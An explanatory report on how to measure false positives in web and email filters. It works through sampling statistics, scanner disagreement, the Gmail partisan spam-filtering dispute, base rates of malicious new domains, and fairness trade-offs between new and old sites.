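Small businesses own most of the sites known to have been wrongly blocked, even though site owners seldom complain in this system. This doesn't show that a small business is more likely to be wrongly blocked than a large one, because small businesses may own most websites, and the paper does not compare their share of complaints with their share of all harmless sites.

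Whether a hacked site counts as a false positive depends on the date. Suppose attackers put a phishing page on the bakery's site on 1 March, the owner removes it on 3 March, and the vendor lifts the block on 1 July. The block was correct for the first two days, then a false positive for the 120 days after the site was clean.

Liu and colleagues argue that compromised sites should not count as false positives, and they separate out such sites when testing their own tool. But their total of accepted complaints includes sites that owners had since cleaned, and they do not report how many. Users mentioned a clean-up in only about 2,400 comments. This probably undercounts the cleaned sites, since more than a third of complaints had no comment and the person complaining may not have known about the attack.

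An operator should therefore report how many sites were harmless when it flagged them, and how long the others stayed blocked after becoming harmless. Making the detector less sensitive could reduce the first figure, but it would also let through more hacked sites that are still dangerous. Rechecking blocked sites reduces the second. Without it, even a filter with an excellent detector can keep clean sites blocked for months. Either mistake does the bakery the same harm for each day it is blocked.

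### Auditing a random sample

An audit avoids the need for someone to complain. The tester draws sites at random, decides which are harmless, runs them through the filter and counts the blocks. Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no wrong block among *n* harmless sites is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

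(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a filter blocks none of the 3,000 harmless sites in a test, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate is below about 0.1%. At 0.1%, the filter would block 10,000 of every 10 million harmless sites. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below about 0.01%, the tester would need to try 30,000 harmless sites and find none blocked.

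An overall rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 2% of harmless sites are on new domains, and that a filter wrongly blocks 5% of these and 0.05% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate is about 0.15%, which looks low, although a harmless new site is a hundred times as likely to be blocked as an old one. A simple random sample of 3,000 harmless sites would include about 60 new ones, and the filter would wrongly block about three of them, too few to measure the difference well.

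The tester should therefore divide the sites into groups before drawing the sample. The most useful groupings are by domain age, traffic, host type (the owner's own domain or a shared service) and page language. With 3,000 sites from each of the two age groups in the example, the tester can expect to find 150 wrong blocks among the new sites and one or two among the old. The tester then weights each group's rate by its share of all harmless sites to get the overall rate.

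Splitting a small sample into too many groups leaves too few sites in each to measure the error rate precisely. Two age groups, two traffic levels, two host types and three languages make 24 combinations. If the tester spreads 3,000 sites evenly across them, each combination gets 125, and finding no errors among 125 sites shows only that the error rate is probably below 2.4%. Testers get more useful results if they test each feature separately first, then use the rest of the sample for the combinations that matter most, such as new sites on shared hosts.

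The calculation also assumes that sites pass or fail independently. If 500 of the 3,000 sites share a host, one blocklist entry could block them all, so the tester learns much less from those 500 than from 500 unrelated sites. Drawing only a few sites from each host reduces this problem.

The list from which sites are sampled also affects which ones get tested. A top list leaves out little-known sites, which most need testing. A crawler's index leaves out pages the crawler has not found. A registry's list includes new and obscure domains but not the sites that customers of a website builder run on its subdomains. An operator can sample from its own traffic, but if it samples visits instead of distinct sites, it will mostly test popular ones. Combining several lists and removing duplicates gives better coverage than any one of them.

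An operator that keeps records of its decisions can, with less work, inspect a random sample of the sites it blocked. Suppose a filter checked two million sites and blocked 10,000, and reviewers find that 30 of 300 sampled blocks were wrong. The estimated false discovery rate is 10%, with a plausible range of roughly 7% to 14%. That implies about 1,000 wrong blocks, and since nearly all of the two million sites are harmless, the false positive rate is about 0.05%. Reviewers could not have measured a rate that low by checking 300 harmless sites. The operator can repeat the calculation for each group, but outsiders usually can't, because they don't have the full list of blocks.

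A tester should record whether an AI assistant opened the page, asked the user for approval, used another site or failed for a technical reason, since "blocked" and "allowed" don't distinguish all these outcomes. Repeating the test also helps, because the assistant may act differently the next time.

### When scanners disagree about a site

Someone still has to decide which sites in the sample are harmless. Many researchers use VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts on files and web addresses from many security scanners. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports on Phishing* (Choo, Nabeel and colleagues, 2023) examined VirusTotal reports from July 2019 to January 2022. The service had up to 95 scanners, and the reports covered 1.58 billion addresses that at least one scanner had marked as malicious.

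The scanners often disagreed. Almost half never detected certain types of attack, and none performed well on every type. Some scanners changed their classification of an address even though its content had not changed. Verdicts were often poor when an address first appeared, and scanners reached their best performance around the fifth day.

This forces the tester to choose how many scanners must flag a site before it counts as harmful. Suppose two scanners flag the bakery's site and the filter under test blocks it. The block counts as correct if the tester requires one flag, but as a false positive if the tester requires three. The filter's measured false positive rate therefore depends partly on the threshold the tester chooses. Liu and colleagues note that there is no agreed threshold. Some of the users who complained to the vendor treated one to three flags on VirusTotal as evidence that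 a site was harmless.

Flags from several scanners are not always independent. Choo and colleagues found that 27% of scanners that detect phishing had verdicts that correlated strongly with another scanner's. They advise giving less weight to flags from correlated scanners, and requiring more flags for phishing than for malware. An error can also spread from one company to another. Liu and colleagues suspect that domains their vendor flags end up in outside sources such as VirusTotal. A tester who then used VirusTotal to check that vendor's filter could mistake the vendor's own error for independent confirmation.

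The absence of VirusTotal flags is weak evidence that a site is harmless, because VirusTotal missed a notable number of malicious domains compared with the 25 sources the vendor used. If a tester wrongly labels a few harmful sites as harmless, a filter that correctly blocks them will appear to have made false positives. With six such sites in a sample of 3,000, a filter that blocked five of them and no harmless sites would appear to have a false positive rate of 0.17%. The tester should recheck every apparent false positive before counting it.

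Careful hand labelling can introduce a different bias. Choo and colleagues had two experts examine a sample of addresses that were new to VirusTotal. The experts called an address benign only if it showed no sign of phishing or malware and had operated for more than three months, because malicious addresses rarely last that long. The team then dropped every address whose content changed or on which the experts disagreed, leaving 421 benign and 352 malicious addresses.

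These rules make sense for a study that needs reliable labels, but they keep new sites, such as that of a bakery that opened last month, and sites that confused the experts out of the benign group. A filter is probably most likely to make mistakes on those sites, so a false positive rate measured without them will tend to be too low, and it doesn't measure errors on new sites at all. A tester could include new sites by labeling them provisionally and checking them again after three months, or by asking their owners to prove who they are.

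### Sending matched items through the filter

A tester can find out whether a feature causes blocks by comparing items that differ only in that feature. For example, the tester could put the same harmless bakery page on 500 pairs of domains, each with one new and one old domain that share a host and a type of name. The test for an effect of age uses only the pairs in which the filter blocks one site and not the other. Suppose the filter blocks only the new site in 18 pairs and only the old site in three. If age made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 670 tests. The estimated effect of being new is 15 extra blocks per 500 sites, or three percentage points.

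The bias comes from using artificial sites. They have no customers, reviews or incoming links, so a filter may treat them more harshly than a real bakery's site. The test measures the effect of age on sites like these, but a real new site may have other features that make it more or less likely to be blocked.

The best-known comparison of this kind, *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022) by Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, studied how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo treated campaign emails during the 2020 US election. Spam filtering is only an analogy for web filtering, because spam filters also remove mail that is unwanted but harmless. But the senders are in much the same position as site owners, because someone else's mail service controls the filter.

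The team created 102 email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for messages from two presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates. They collected 318,108 emails between July and November 2020. In the 22 accounts per service where they left all the emails untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones to spam. Outlook sent 95.8% of Democratic emails and 75.4% of Republican ones to spam. On Yahoo, the share sent to spam was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic emails.

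The two parties may have written different kinds of email, so the raw gap doesn't show that a filter treats similar messages differently. The researchers couldn't have both parties send identical emails, so they used propensity score matching. They trained a model to estimate from an email's features how likely it was to come from one party, and paired emails from opposite parties that had nearly equal scores. One comparison used ten features of form, such as length, capital letters, links and images. Six others used words associated with particular topics.

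The gaps remained in all these comparisons. In Gmail, the gap narrowed by about 17 percentage points for emails about campaigns and events and by about 16 for emails about political issues, but it stayed above 40 points. Part of the narrowing came from subjects with almost no Democratic counterpart. For instance, Gmail had sent nearly all Republican emails about the "radical left" to spam, and few of those had a match.

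Even with this matching, the gap could reflect the senders' reputations instead of their politics. Iqbal and colleagues did not match the sender's network address, because they thought most campaigns used large marketing companies that a filter was unlikely to penalize. But the parties relied partly on different companies, and the researchers could not see how often other recipients had reported each sender. They also matched form and topics separately, so two emails in a pair could be alike in one and differ in the other. They acknowledge that the filters may have learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam, and say they have no reason to believe the companies that run the filters created the biases deliberately.

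### What users could change

In the other 12 accounts on each service, the team tested whether a user's actions changed the result. Four accounts read every email, four moved everything from the inbox to spam, and four moved everything from spam to the inbox. Reading made almost no difference on any service, but the other two actions had a strong effect on Gmail.

| Gmail accounts | Democratic emails in spam | Republican emails in spam |
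|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| After moving inbox emails to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| After moving spam emails to the inbox | 0% | 5.34% |

Moving emails out of spam had little effect on how Outlook and Yahoo filtered later ones. On Outlook, the share of emails sent to spam fell by about five percentage points for Democrats and eight for Republicans, and most of the emails still went to spam. The age, ethnicity and gender the team assigned to the accounts made no difference on any service.

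The Gmail result means that the 67.6% figure does not apply to people who regularly correct their filter. But to correct it, they have to look in the spam folder, and Iqbal and colleagues point out that users seldom do. To measure what a typical user experiences, a tester should include both fresh accounts and accounts with realistic histories, and report the results separately.

### The dispute over Gmail's filter

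Republican Party committees used the study in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law. They argued that Gmail's filter amounted to an illegal corporate contribution to Democrats. Google (2022) replied that the study had used only 34 Gmail accounts, while Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users. It also objected that the study had not examined senders' network addresses and domains, or whether senders had authenticated their emails to prove that the messages really came from them. Google said that user feedback was central to its filter, and quoted one of the study's lead authors, who had told the *Washington Post* that "Gmail isn't biased like the way it's being portrayed".

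The objection that there were too few accounts is fairly weak for the untouched accounts, because Gmail treated all 22 similarly and each received many emails. It is stronger for the tests of user behaviour, which had only four accounts each. The missing information about senders seriously weakens any claim that Gmail penalized Republicans for their politics, but the difference in outcomes remains. A campaign with a poor technical setup still loses emails to the filter, just as it would if the filter were biased against it, but it can fix the setup.

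The FEC voted 6–0 to dismiss the complaint, according to its case page, *MUR #7991*. The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023) concluded that Google ran the filter for commercial reasons and not to influence an election, which settled the legal question even if the filter did affect the parties differently. It also noted that Google had not explained the difference "with any specificity". The outside researchers did not have Google's data on sender reputation and user reports, which could have been used to test its explanation.

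The Republican National Committee (RNC) also sued, alleging that Gmail had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September 2022. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case in January 2026 in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). The judges noted that the RNC was not a Gmail user and that Google provided the filter to its users. They accepted that harm to the RNC was arguably foreseeable, but found that a legal duty of care could discourage useful spam filtering, and that this outweighed the limited harm alleged. The ruling sets no precedent and does not decide how often Gmail's filter was wrong. *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, offers a simpler explanation, that the disparity may have arisen because Republican emails looked more like spam.

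The dispute had meanwhile moved to another regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson (2025), warned Google's parent company in *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* that partisan filtering could break consumer protection law. The letter relied on news reports, including one that Gmail had flagged links to WinRed, a Republican donation platform, as suspicious. Google replied that its filters "apply equally" regardless of ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with "partisan" spam filters*. Both could be right about the facts, because a filter that applies the same rule to everyone can still block one group much more often.

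The economists Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell later estimated the donations lost to spam filtering, as Barrabi (2026) reports in the *New York Post* story *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*. They estimated that first-time WinRed donations fell 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo between 30 June and 15 September 2025. The period ended when Google stopped using an outside spam blocklist that had wrongly flagged emails. They put the combined loss from this drop and an earlier one on Outlook at 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million.

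That is about $820 for each missing donation, which is a lot for a first gift by email. The total may include later gifts from the same people, but Barrabi does not explain the calculation. Comparing donations with normal levels is also weaker than a matched test, because donations rise and fall for other reasons. Site owners could still find the method useful. A bakery that knows when it was wrongly blocked could compare its orders from that period with those before and after, and with those of a similar shop that the filter did not block.

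*Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google opened its Verified Sender Program to qualifying political committees on 8 September 2026. Their emails avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering if they meet verification and security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3%. The exemption does not cover newsletters from businesses such as a bakery. It also makes the 2020 study hard to repeat on Gmail, because a committee's emails may now reach the inbox without going through the filter the researchers tested.

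## Checking new and little-known sites

A bakery that opened last week has a website with no history. Security companies have never seen it, hardly anyone links to it, and it isn't on any list of popular sites. Phishing sites usually have no history either, so filters treat this as a warning sign. The bakery has to wait or find another way to show that it is genuine, because improving its pages won't remove the warning sign.

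### Why a missing record counts against a site

Phishers have good reason to use new domains, because no blocklist contains them yet. Spamhaus, which compiles widely used blocklists, explains in its *Domain Reputation Update* (2026) that defenders usually discover such a domain only after the phishing campaign has started.

Threat lists often seem to add malicious domains too late, when the campaign may be nearly over. *The Risks and Dangers of New Domains*, a blog post from DNSFilter, which sells network filters, cites 2021 research in which a third of phishing and scam pages were inactive within 24 hours and half within five days. DNSFilter's own research found that domains appeared on a threat list an average of just over ten days after registration. The two periods start at different moments, so the comparison is only rough.

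Spamhaus says that people rarely use a domain for legitimate purposes within 24 hours of registering it, while criminals register and discard hundreds a day. A domain that is a few hours old is therefore more suspicious than one that is three weeks old, since many real businesses have put up a site by then. Spamhaus also stresses that a new domain is not bad in itself.

Because filters check a domain's age, some attackers register domains and leave them unused for months. Filter makers have responded by also tracking when a domain first becomes active. Netskope's *Best Practices* (2025), a guide from another security vendor, describes a separate category for newly observed domains, which may have been registered much earlier. This catches some of the aged domains, but it also extends suspicion to any site with few visitors. A bakery could have owned its domain for ten years and still count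 as newly observed if none of the vendor's customers had ever visited it. DNSFilter has a similar category but advises against blocking domains in it on the first visit, because every domain falls into it once and most are harmless.

### How many new domains are malicious

The case for suspecting new domains rests on how often they are malicious. The most detailed recent estimate comes from *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) by Interisle, a consulting firm that tracks cybercrime. It covers generic domains, which have endings such as .com and .shop that don't belong to a country. People and companies registered 84,961,989 of these in 2025. By 18 May 2026, 8,496,811 of them, or 10%, had appeared on blocklists.

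Interisle treats the 10% as a minimum and projects a total of about 20%. More than two million domains created in 2024 were not added to blocklists until the second half of 2025, so Interisle expects the count for 2025 to rise to about 10.1 million by the end of 2026. It then adds two domains for every three on a blocklist, which brings the total to 16.8 million, because ICANN's researchers had found unlisted domains in roughly that ratio to listed ones in the same registration batches.

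The second step is less certain. The projection assumes 67% more domains, but Interisle's own checks of four endings found 38% to 63% more, which would give a total of 16% to 19%. ICANN's researchers, however, thought their ratio was probably too low because they had left out the largest batches.

The .loan domain ending shows how many domains blocklists can miss. It grew from 7,000 domains in January 2024 to 132,258 in September 2025, and about 100,000 of the names consisted only of digits. Blocklists had caught 76,892 of the domains, and Interisle linked another 31,777 to those through their registrars, registration times, hosting and name patterns. When the first of these registrations came up for renewal, the renewal rate fell to 4.6%, which would be hard to explain if many of them belonged to real businesses.

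In CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*, Christian Dawson criticizes Interisle for counting every blocklisted domain as malicious. Dawson heads the i2Coalition, a trade association whose members include companies that would have to act on such findings. He argues that a blocklist entry is not proof of abuse. Blocklists exist for quick decisions that an operator can reverse, so moderate suspicion is enough for an entry, and some entries don't specify a kind of abuse. Each list also has its own false positives, so using more lists adds entries without necessarily making the count more accurate.

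The choice of lists matters. Interisle's sources listed 14.9 million domains in 2025, while the NetBeacon Institute's sources listed about 375,000. NetBeacon counts only phishing and malware. Most of the gap comes from what each organisation counts and how many lists it uses, so the gap doesn't measure anyone's error rate.

Replying for Interisle in *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse*, Aaron (2026) argues that blocklists understate the problem. Blocklist providers have a commercial reason to avoid false positives, and many unlabeled entries lead to scams, which the domain industry's contractual definition of abuse leaves out. The best evidence that blocklists miss a lot is in Interisle's report: the FBI published more than 332,000 domains that it had traced to FUNNULL, a company that supplies infrastructure to scammers, and only 56.6% of them had appeared on the blocklists.

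That comparison supports Aaron on missed domains, but it doesn't measure how many listed domains are harmless, and a list can make both mistakes. Interisle says that its chosen lists have very low false positive rates but gives no figure. Dawson is too relaxed when he calls the harm from a false positive at the network's edge "small and quickly corrected", because half of the complaints that Liu and colleagues studied arrived more than 120 days after the detection.

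The count is also partly circular. Interisle classes about 98% of the listed domains as malicious registrations, meaning that a criminal bought the domain rather than hijacking someone else's. CleanDNS, which processes abuse reports, had complained that an earlier Interisle report did not explain how it made this distinction. The 2026 report does explain it, and under the first criterion, Interisle considers any domain malicious if it reaches a blocklist within 90 days of registration. If a list wrongly included the bakery in its second week, the bakery would be counted as a criminal registration, making new domains look slightly more dangerous than they are.

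Errors of this kind would barely change the base rate. If 5% of the entries were wrong, the rate would fall from 10% to 9.5%. The 10% figure could still be accurate enough for setting a filter, even though about 425,000 of the entries would be harmless domains.

The base rate varies much more with the kind of domain an owner buys. Interisle found that 4.9% of the .com domains created in 2025 had appeared on blocklists, compared with 7.4% for .shop and 34.6% for .top. The share was 51.8% for .pizza, an ending that a real pizzeria might naturally choose. Registrars differ even more, from under 5% at GoDaddy to 88% at NICENIC. Country endings such as .de appear to be safer on average, since they make up 37% of all domains but only about 18% of blocklisted ones.

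Interisle's figures are shares of registered domains, but a filter checks only the domains that someone tries to open. Many registered domains never get a website, while criminals send out thousands of links to theirs. An operator should therefore measure the base rate in its own traffic and use Interisle's figures as a rough check.

### Blocking every new domain

Some filters can block a domain just because it is new. Their makers disagree about how long a domain stays new. Kjiye, who works at the firewall maker Fortinet, gives ten days for its category of newly registered domains. Cloudflare's *Domain categories* sets the limit at 30 days. Palo Alto Networks' *Security-Focused URL Categories* uses 32 days, which the company says its own analysis found to be the best period for catching malicious new domains. The table compares services whose makers also say what a customer should do with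 the category.

| Service | What counts as new | For how long | Default or recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Umbrella | First lookup by any Umbrella user | 24 hours | Reports the domain by default without blocking it |
| DNSFilter, "Very New Domains" | Very recent registration | About 24 hours | Visit only if very confident that the site is safe |
| DNSFilter, "New Domains" | Registration or transfer | 30 days | Visit only if very confident that the site is safe |
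| Netskope | Registration or change of owner | 30 days | Recommends opening the site in an isolated remote browser, with blocking as the second option |
| Palo Alto Networks | Registration | 32 days | Alerts by default, but recommends blocking |

The Palo Alto entry comes from the manual for a version that the company no longer supports, so its current settings may differ. The company has recommended blocking newly registered domains since at least 2019. Help Net Security's *Should you block newly registered domains?* reported the company's finding that seven in ten of them were "malicious, suspicious or not safe for work". That category is far wider than Interisle's, since a site can be unsuitable for an office without endangering visitors. Palo Alto's researchers conceded that some people might find blocking "a bit aggressive" because of false positives, but judged the threat from new domains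 much greater.

A rule that blocks every new domain has a false positive rate of 100% among new domains. If 10% of new domains are malicious, 90% of those it blocks are harmless, and even at Interisle's higher estimate, 80% are. The longer the block lasts, the more owners it affects. If 85 million registrations are spread evenly over a year, about 6.7 million harmless generic domains are less than 32 days old at any moment. Only about 210,000 are less than a day old, and few of those have a working site that people already use.

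DNSFilter acknowledges that blocking all new domains can deny service to valid ones. It says a user is very unlikely to visit one in that period without already knowing about it, and a user who does know about it can have the network's administrator add it to an allowlist. Otherwise, it suggests, the user can wait or get what they need elsewhere. This is reasonable advice for the user, who visits few new sites and loses little by avoiding them. But the bakery can't be reached from any network that applies the rule during the month when its owner is trying to find its first customers, and people who have not yet heard of the bakery won't ask for an exception.

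Some people who run these filters also find 30 days too long. In *New Domain Needs Configurable Number of Days*, a DNSFilter customer named Isaac wrote that the filter produced so many false positives that he had to turn it off, and suggested two or three days instead. DNSFilter later added its 24-hour category. On the forum of NextDNS, another filtering service, a user made a similar request in *Customization of Duration of Newly Registered Domains* and was told that someone else had wanted 60 days. These are individual comments, but Isaac's points to a problem an operator might overlook, which is that customers may switch off a rule that is too broad and lose its protection entirely.

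Cisco is the most cautious of these companies. It says that a significant portion of the domains in its category are not malicious, and it strongly recommends that customers start with reports only. It exempts very popular domains. Cisco can list a domain only after it sees a lookup, and listing takes about five minutes or longer. Blocking the category can therefore miss the first visitor to a phishing site and still block later visitors to a harmless new site such as the bakery's.

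This rule can block little-known domains long after registration. Cisco finds new domains in a sample of its records, and a domain with very few lookups may not appear in the sample for some time, according to a Cisco support article. In *Domain Classified as "Newly Seen Domains" Days After Initially Seen*, a post on Cisco's forum, rkbeetle described an angry client who had registered a domain in November and worked on it without trouble for two days in January before the filter blocked it as newly seen. A busy site would probably have entered the category within minutes of its first visit and left it a day later.

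None of the assistant makers' documents discussed earlier describes such a fixed age limit. But an assistant that browses from an employee's computer normally uses the employer's network, so a rule written for staff can also block the assistant.

### How age changes the evidence a filter needs

A classifier can use a domain's age more carefully by combining it with evidence from the page. If 10% of new domains are harmful, the odds of harm are 1 to 9, or one harmful domain for every nine harmless ones. Each piece of evidence then multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the evidence occurs on harmful sites as on harmless ones.

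Suppose a filter blocks a site once the probability of harm reaches 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. For a new domain, the odds start at 1 to 9, so the evidence has to multiply them by 81. No source gives an equally reliable base rate for old domains, so the 0.5% in the table is an assumption.

| | New domain | Old domain |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 0.5% (assumed) |
| Odds of harm before looking at the page | 1 to 9 | 1 to 199 |
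| Odds at which the filter blocks | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Likelihood ratio needed | 81 | 1,791 |

The bakery's order page might have a login form next to a payment company's logo. If that combination were 200 times as common on phishing sites as on harmless ones, the probability of harm would be about 50% on an old domain, and the filter would let the page through. For the same page on a new domain, the probability would be about 96%, and the filter would block it.

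If the filter's probabilities are correct, it blocks at most 1.2% of harmless new sites. It blocks a new site only on evidence that is at least 81 times as common on harmful sites as on harmless ones. Such evidence can't appear on more than 100% of harmful sites, so it can appear on at most one harmless site in 81. The same reasoning gives a limit of 0.06% for old sites. Both limits are far below the 100% under a rule based on age alone, but the limit for new sites is 22 times the limit for old ones.

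The evidence a filter needs depends on the base rate its operator assumes. At Interisle's upper estimate of 20%, a likelihood ratio of 36 is enough. A new .com domain would require about 175, and a new .pizza domain only about 8. An operator that accepted the old figure of seven in ten would need about 4, and many small shops have something on their pages that is four times as common on phishing sites as on legitimate ones.

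The probabilities are often wrong in a way that hurts new sites further. A new site has few links pointing to it, no customer reviews and no place in a popularity ranking. Suppose each of these gaps is three times as common among harmful sites as among harmless ones across the whole web. A classifier that treats them as separate pieces of evidence will multiply 3 by 3 by 3 to get 27, and will need only another factor of 3 to reach 81. But nearly all new sites have these gaps, including the harmless ones, so the gaps add almost no evidence once the filter knows a site is new, and the classifier has in effect counted the site's newness four times. An operator can catch this mistake by measuring each signal separately among new sites, and by checking whether about 90% of the new sites given a 90% probability of being harmful are harmful.

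### Equally trustworthy blocks and equal error rates

It might seem fair to ask that a filter treat new and old sites equally. That can mean that its blocks are equally likely to be right in both groups, or that harmless sites in both groups run the same risk. An identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, in work on scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend, shows how these two demands conflict. It uses four quantities, each measured within one group of sites:

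- *p* is the base rate.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful sites that the filter blocks.
- FPR is the false positive rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of blocked sites that are harmful, so it equals one minus the false discovery rate.

Of all the sites in the group, the filter rightly blocks a share of *p* × TPR and wrongly blocks a share of (1 − *p*) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the wrong blocks equal the right ones multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for the wrong blocks equal and dividing by 1 − *p* gives

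FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If a filter catches the same share of harmful domains in two groups (its true positive rate, TPR) and the same share of its blocks are correct (its positive predictive value, PPV), the group with the higher base rate of harmful domains must have the higher false positive rate. The table applies this to 100,000 new and 100,000 old domains, with a filter that catches 90% of the harmful domains in both groups and 95% of whose blocks are correct.

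| | New domains | Old domains |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,000 | 500 |
| Harmless | 90,000 | 99,500 |
| Harmful and blocked | 9,000 | 450 |
| Harmless and blocked | 474 | 24 |
| False positive rate | 0.53% | 0.024% |

This filter is 22 times as likely to block a harmless site if the site is new. Its warnings still would not look biased, because users can trust them equally on new and old sites.

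The operator could equalize the false positive rates by raising the rate for old sites to 0.53%, but it would then wrongly block about 524 old sites while rightly blocking 450. More than half of its blocks on old sites would be wrong, and new sites would be no better off. It could instead lower the rate for new sites to 0.024%. If 95% of its blocks on new sites were still correct, it could catch only about 4% of the harmful new sites, and the rest would reach users. To keep catching 90% of them at that rate, it would need evidence good enough to make 99.8% of its blocks on new sites correct. The two groups would then have the same false positive rate, but blocks on new sites would be correct more often than blocks on old ones.

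With base rates this far apart, a filter can't have the same false positive rate for both groups and also make blocks that are equally likely to be correct, unless it makes no false positives or catches very different shares of the harmful sites in each group. This constraint is arithmetic, so a better model doesn't remove it. An operator that says its filter is fair to new sites should say which of these two kinds of fairness it means.

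Better evidence can still lower both rates. If the share of correct blocks rose from 95% to 99.5% while the filter still caught 90% of harmful sites, the false positive rate for new sites would fall from 0.53% to 0.05%. The ratio would still be 22, but nine out of ten wrongly blocked owners would no longer be blocked, which matters more to an owner than the ratio. New sites also have an advantage over the defendants in Chouldechova's example because they leave the high-risk group just by getting older.

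The false positive rate among new sites also depends on the disputed base rate of abuse. With the same filter, it would be about 1.2% if 20% of new sites were abusive, and 0.25% if 5% were. But the gap between new and old domains comes from the difference in their base rates. A narrower definition of abuse would lower the count for both, so it would not necessarily bring their false positive rates closer together.

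### Popularity as a sign of safety

Filters often use popularity as a sign of safety, and an old site can be as obscure as a new one. Developers use popularity when they train a classifier, and operators use it again when they decide which sites to exempt from the classifier.

Developers need thousands of pages they can assume are harmless to train a classifier, and a list of popular sites is the easiest place to get them. *PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2024) trained a detector built on a small language model, using an existing collection of 30,000 phishing pages from a blocklist and 30,000 harmless pages from the Alexa ranking, which listed the web's most popular sites until 2022. The model processed the parts of a page's code that visitors read or interact with, such as headings, links, forms and footers.

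In this collection, the phishing pages contained fewer code elements than the harmless ones. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh explain that a phishing page mainly has to collect a password, while a harmless site has many functions to offer. They also included footers because harmless sites tend to have more links and information there. These patterns hold for the popular sites in the collection, but a baker who builds a site in an evening may make a single page with a heading, a photo, an order form and no footer. That page could look more like phishing than like a harmless site to a model trained on these examples.

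The usual test would not reveal the problem. The two researchers trained the model on 70% of the collection and tested it on the other 30%, so the harmless test pages came from the same popularity ranking. A false positive rate measured this way applies to popular sites and may be much too low for small ones. PhishLang is now an old system, and newer models that can work out what a page is for may do better with plain pages, depending on what their developers test them on. Anyone buying or judging a classifier should ask where its harmless examples came from and test it on some small, plainly built sites.

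An allowlist can overrule the classifier's verdict, and allowlists favour popular sites. The security vendor that Liu and colleagues studied exempts domains that have stayed among the top million on a public list for 30 days, along with the million domains that its own customers visit most. If the classifier wrongly flags a famous shop, the allowlist will usually correct the mistake before anyone sees it, but it won't help a little-known bakery that is on neither list.

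Liu and colleagues checked how well public lists of popular sites could have prevented the false positives that users reported. They combined four lists and looked for each reported site's root domain (the part of the name that someone registers, such as example.com). Only about 38% of the root domains appeared on any of the lists at any point between 2019 and 2024. In a separate ranking based on visits by Chrome users, about half ranked "below 5 million" at their most popular, which probably means that at least five million sites had more visitors.

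These figures show that many of the remaining mistakes fall on obscure sites, but not that the vendor's detectors make more mistakes about them. The vendor had already used allowlists to remove popular domains, so obscure ones were bound to make up much of what was left. The 38% is also probably too high, because a domain that made a list once in five years may well have been missing from it on the day of the block.

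A longer allowlist is not a good solution. Liu and colleagues point out that lists of a million domains already contain many malicious ones, and they expect that extending them to five or ten million would let through an unacceptable number of attacks. Popularity rankings can also be faked, as researchers showed with the Alexa list, and criminals have more reason to do this than the owners of small legitimate sites.

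Evidence about who is behind a site would help the bakery more. The same team built a tool that searches the web for such evidence and accepts it only if a chain of sources leads back to a government organisation. On reported sites that the vendor had already reviewed, 99% of the sites the tool cleared were cleared correctly, and it cleared about 69% of the sites it should have. It missed the rest mainly because the evidence came from sources it doesn't accept, such as social media. A bakery might pass this test in its first week if it has an entry in a public business register, but it would not pass if it is known only through its Instagram account.

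### Safari's warnings about new sites

In July 2026, developers on Apple's forum described warnings that seemed to appear simply because a site was new. The thread *Possible increase in false positive “Fraudulent Website Warning” detections in Safari (2026)* begins with a post by the owner of skvoz.net and skvoz.org, who registered both domains on 15 July. A week later Safari was warning visitors that the sites were fraudulent. The owner found no problem in Google's Safe Browsing lookup or on VirusTotal, and other browsers opened both sites normally.

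A second developer had a similar experience with lastfix.app, which went live around 12 July. After the warning appeared, the developer moved the product to lastfix.video and redirected the old address there. Safari flagged the new domain when it was only hours old. The developer also reported that Safari stores Google's and Apple's lists separately. If so, an owner who gets a clean result from Google's lookup still can't tell whether the site is on Apple's list.

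A later poster in the thread concluded that the most likely cause was the domains' hosting company, although the case at first looks like a filter penalizing new domains. The poster looked up the network addresses and found that all four domains were hosted by the same company, Aeza. The post links to an article about US sanctions on Aeza in 2025 and describes it as a "bulletproof" host, the trade's term for a company that keeps criminals' sites online despite complaints.

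That explains the warnings at least as well as the domains' age does. Palo Alto's manual classes any site on a bulletproof host as high-risk, so at least one other filter uses this signal. The redirect could explain the fourth warning, because attackers also use redirects to move visitors from a blocked domain to a fresh one. All three causes may have contributed, since the new sites had no history to offset a bad address. We can't tell from the thread, because Apple did not reply in it, nobody independent confirmed that the sites were harmless, and people whose new sites opened normally in Safari had no reason to post.

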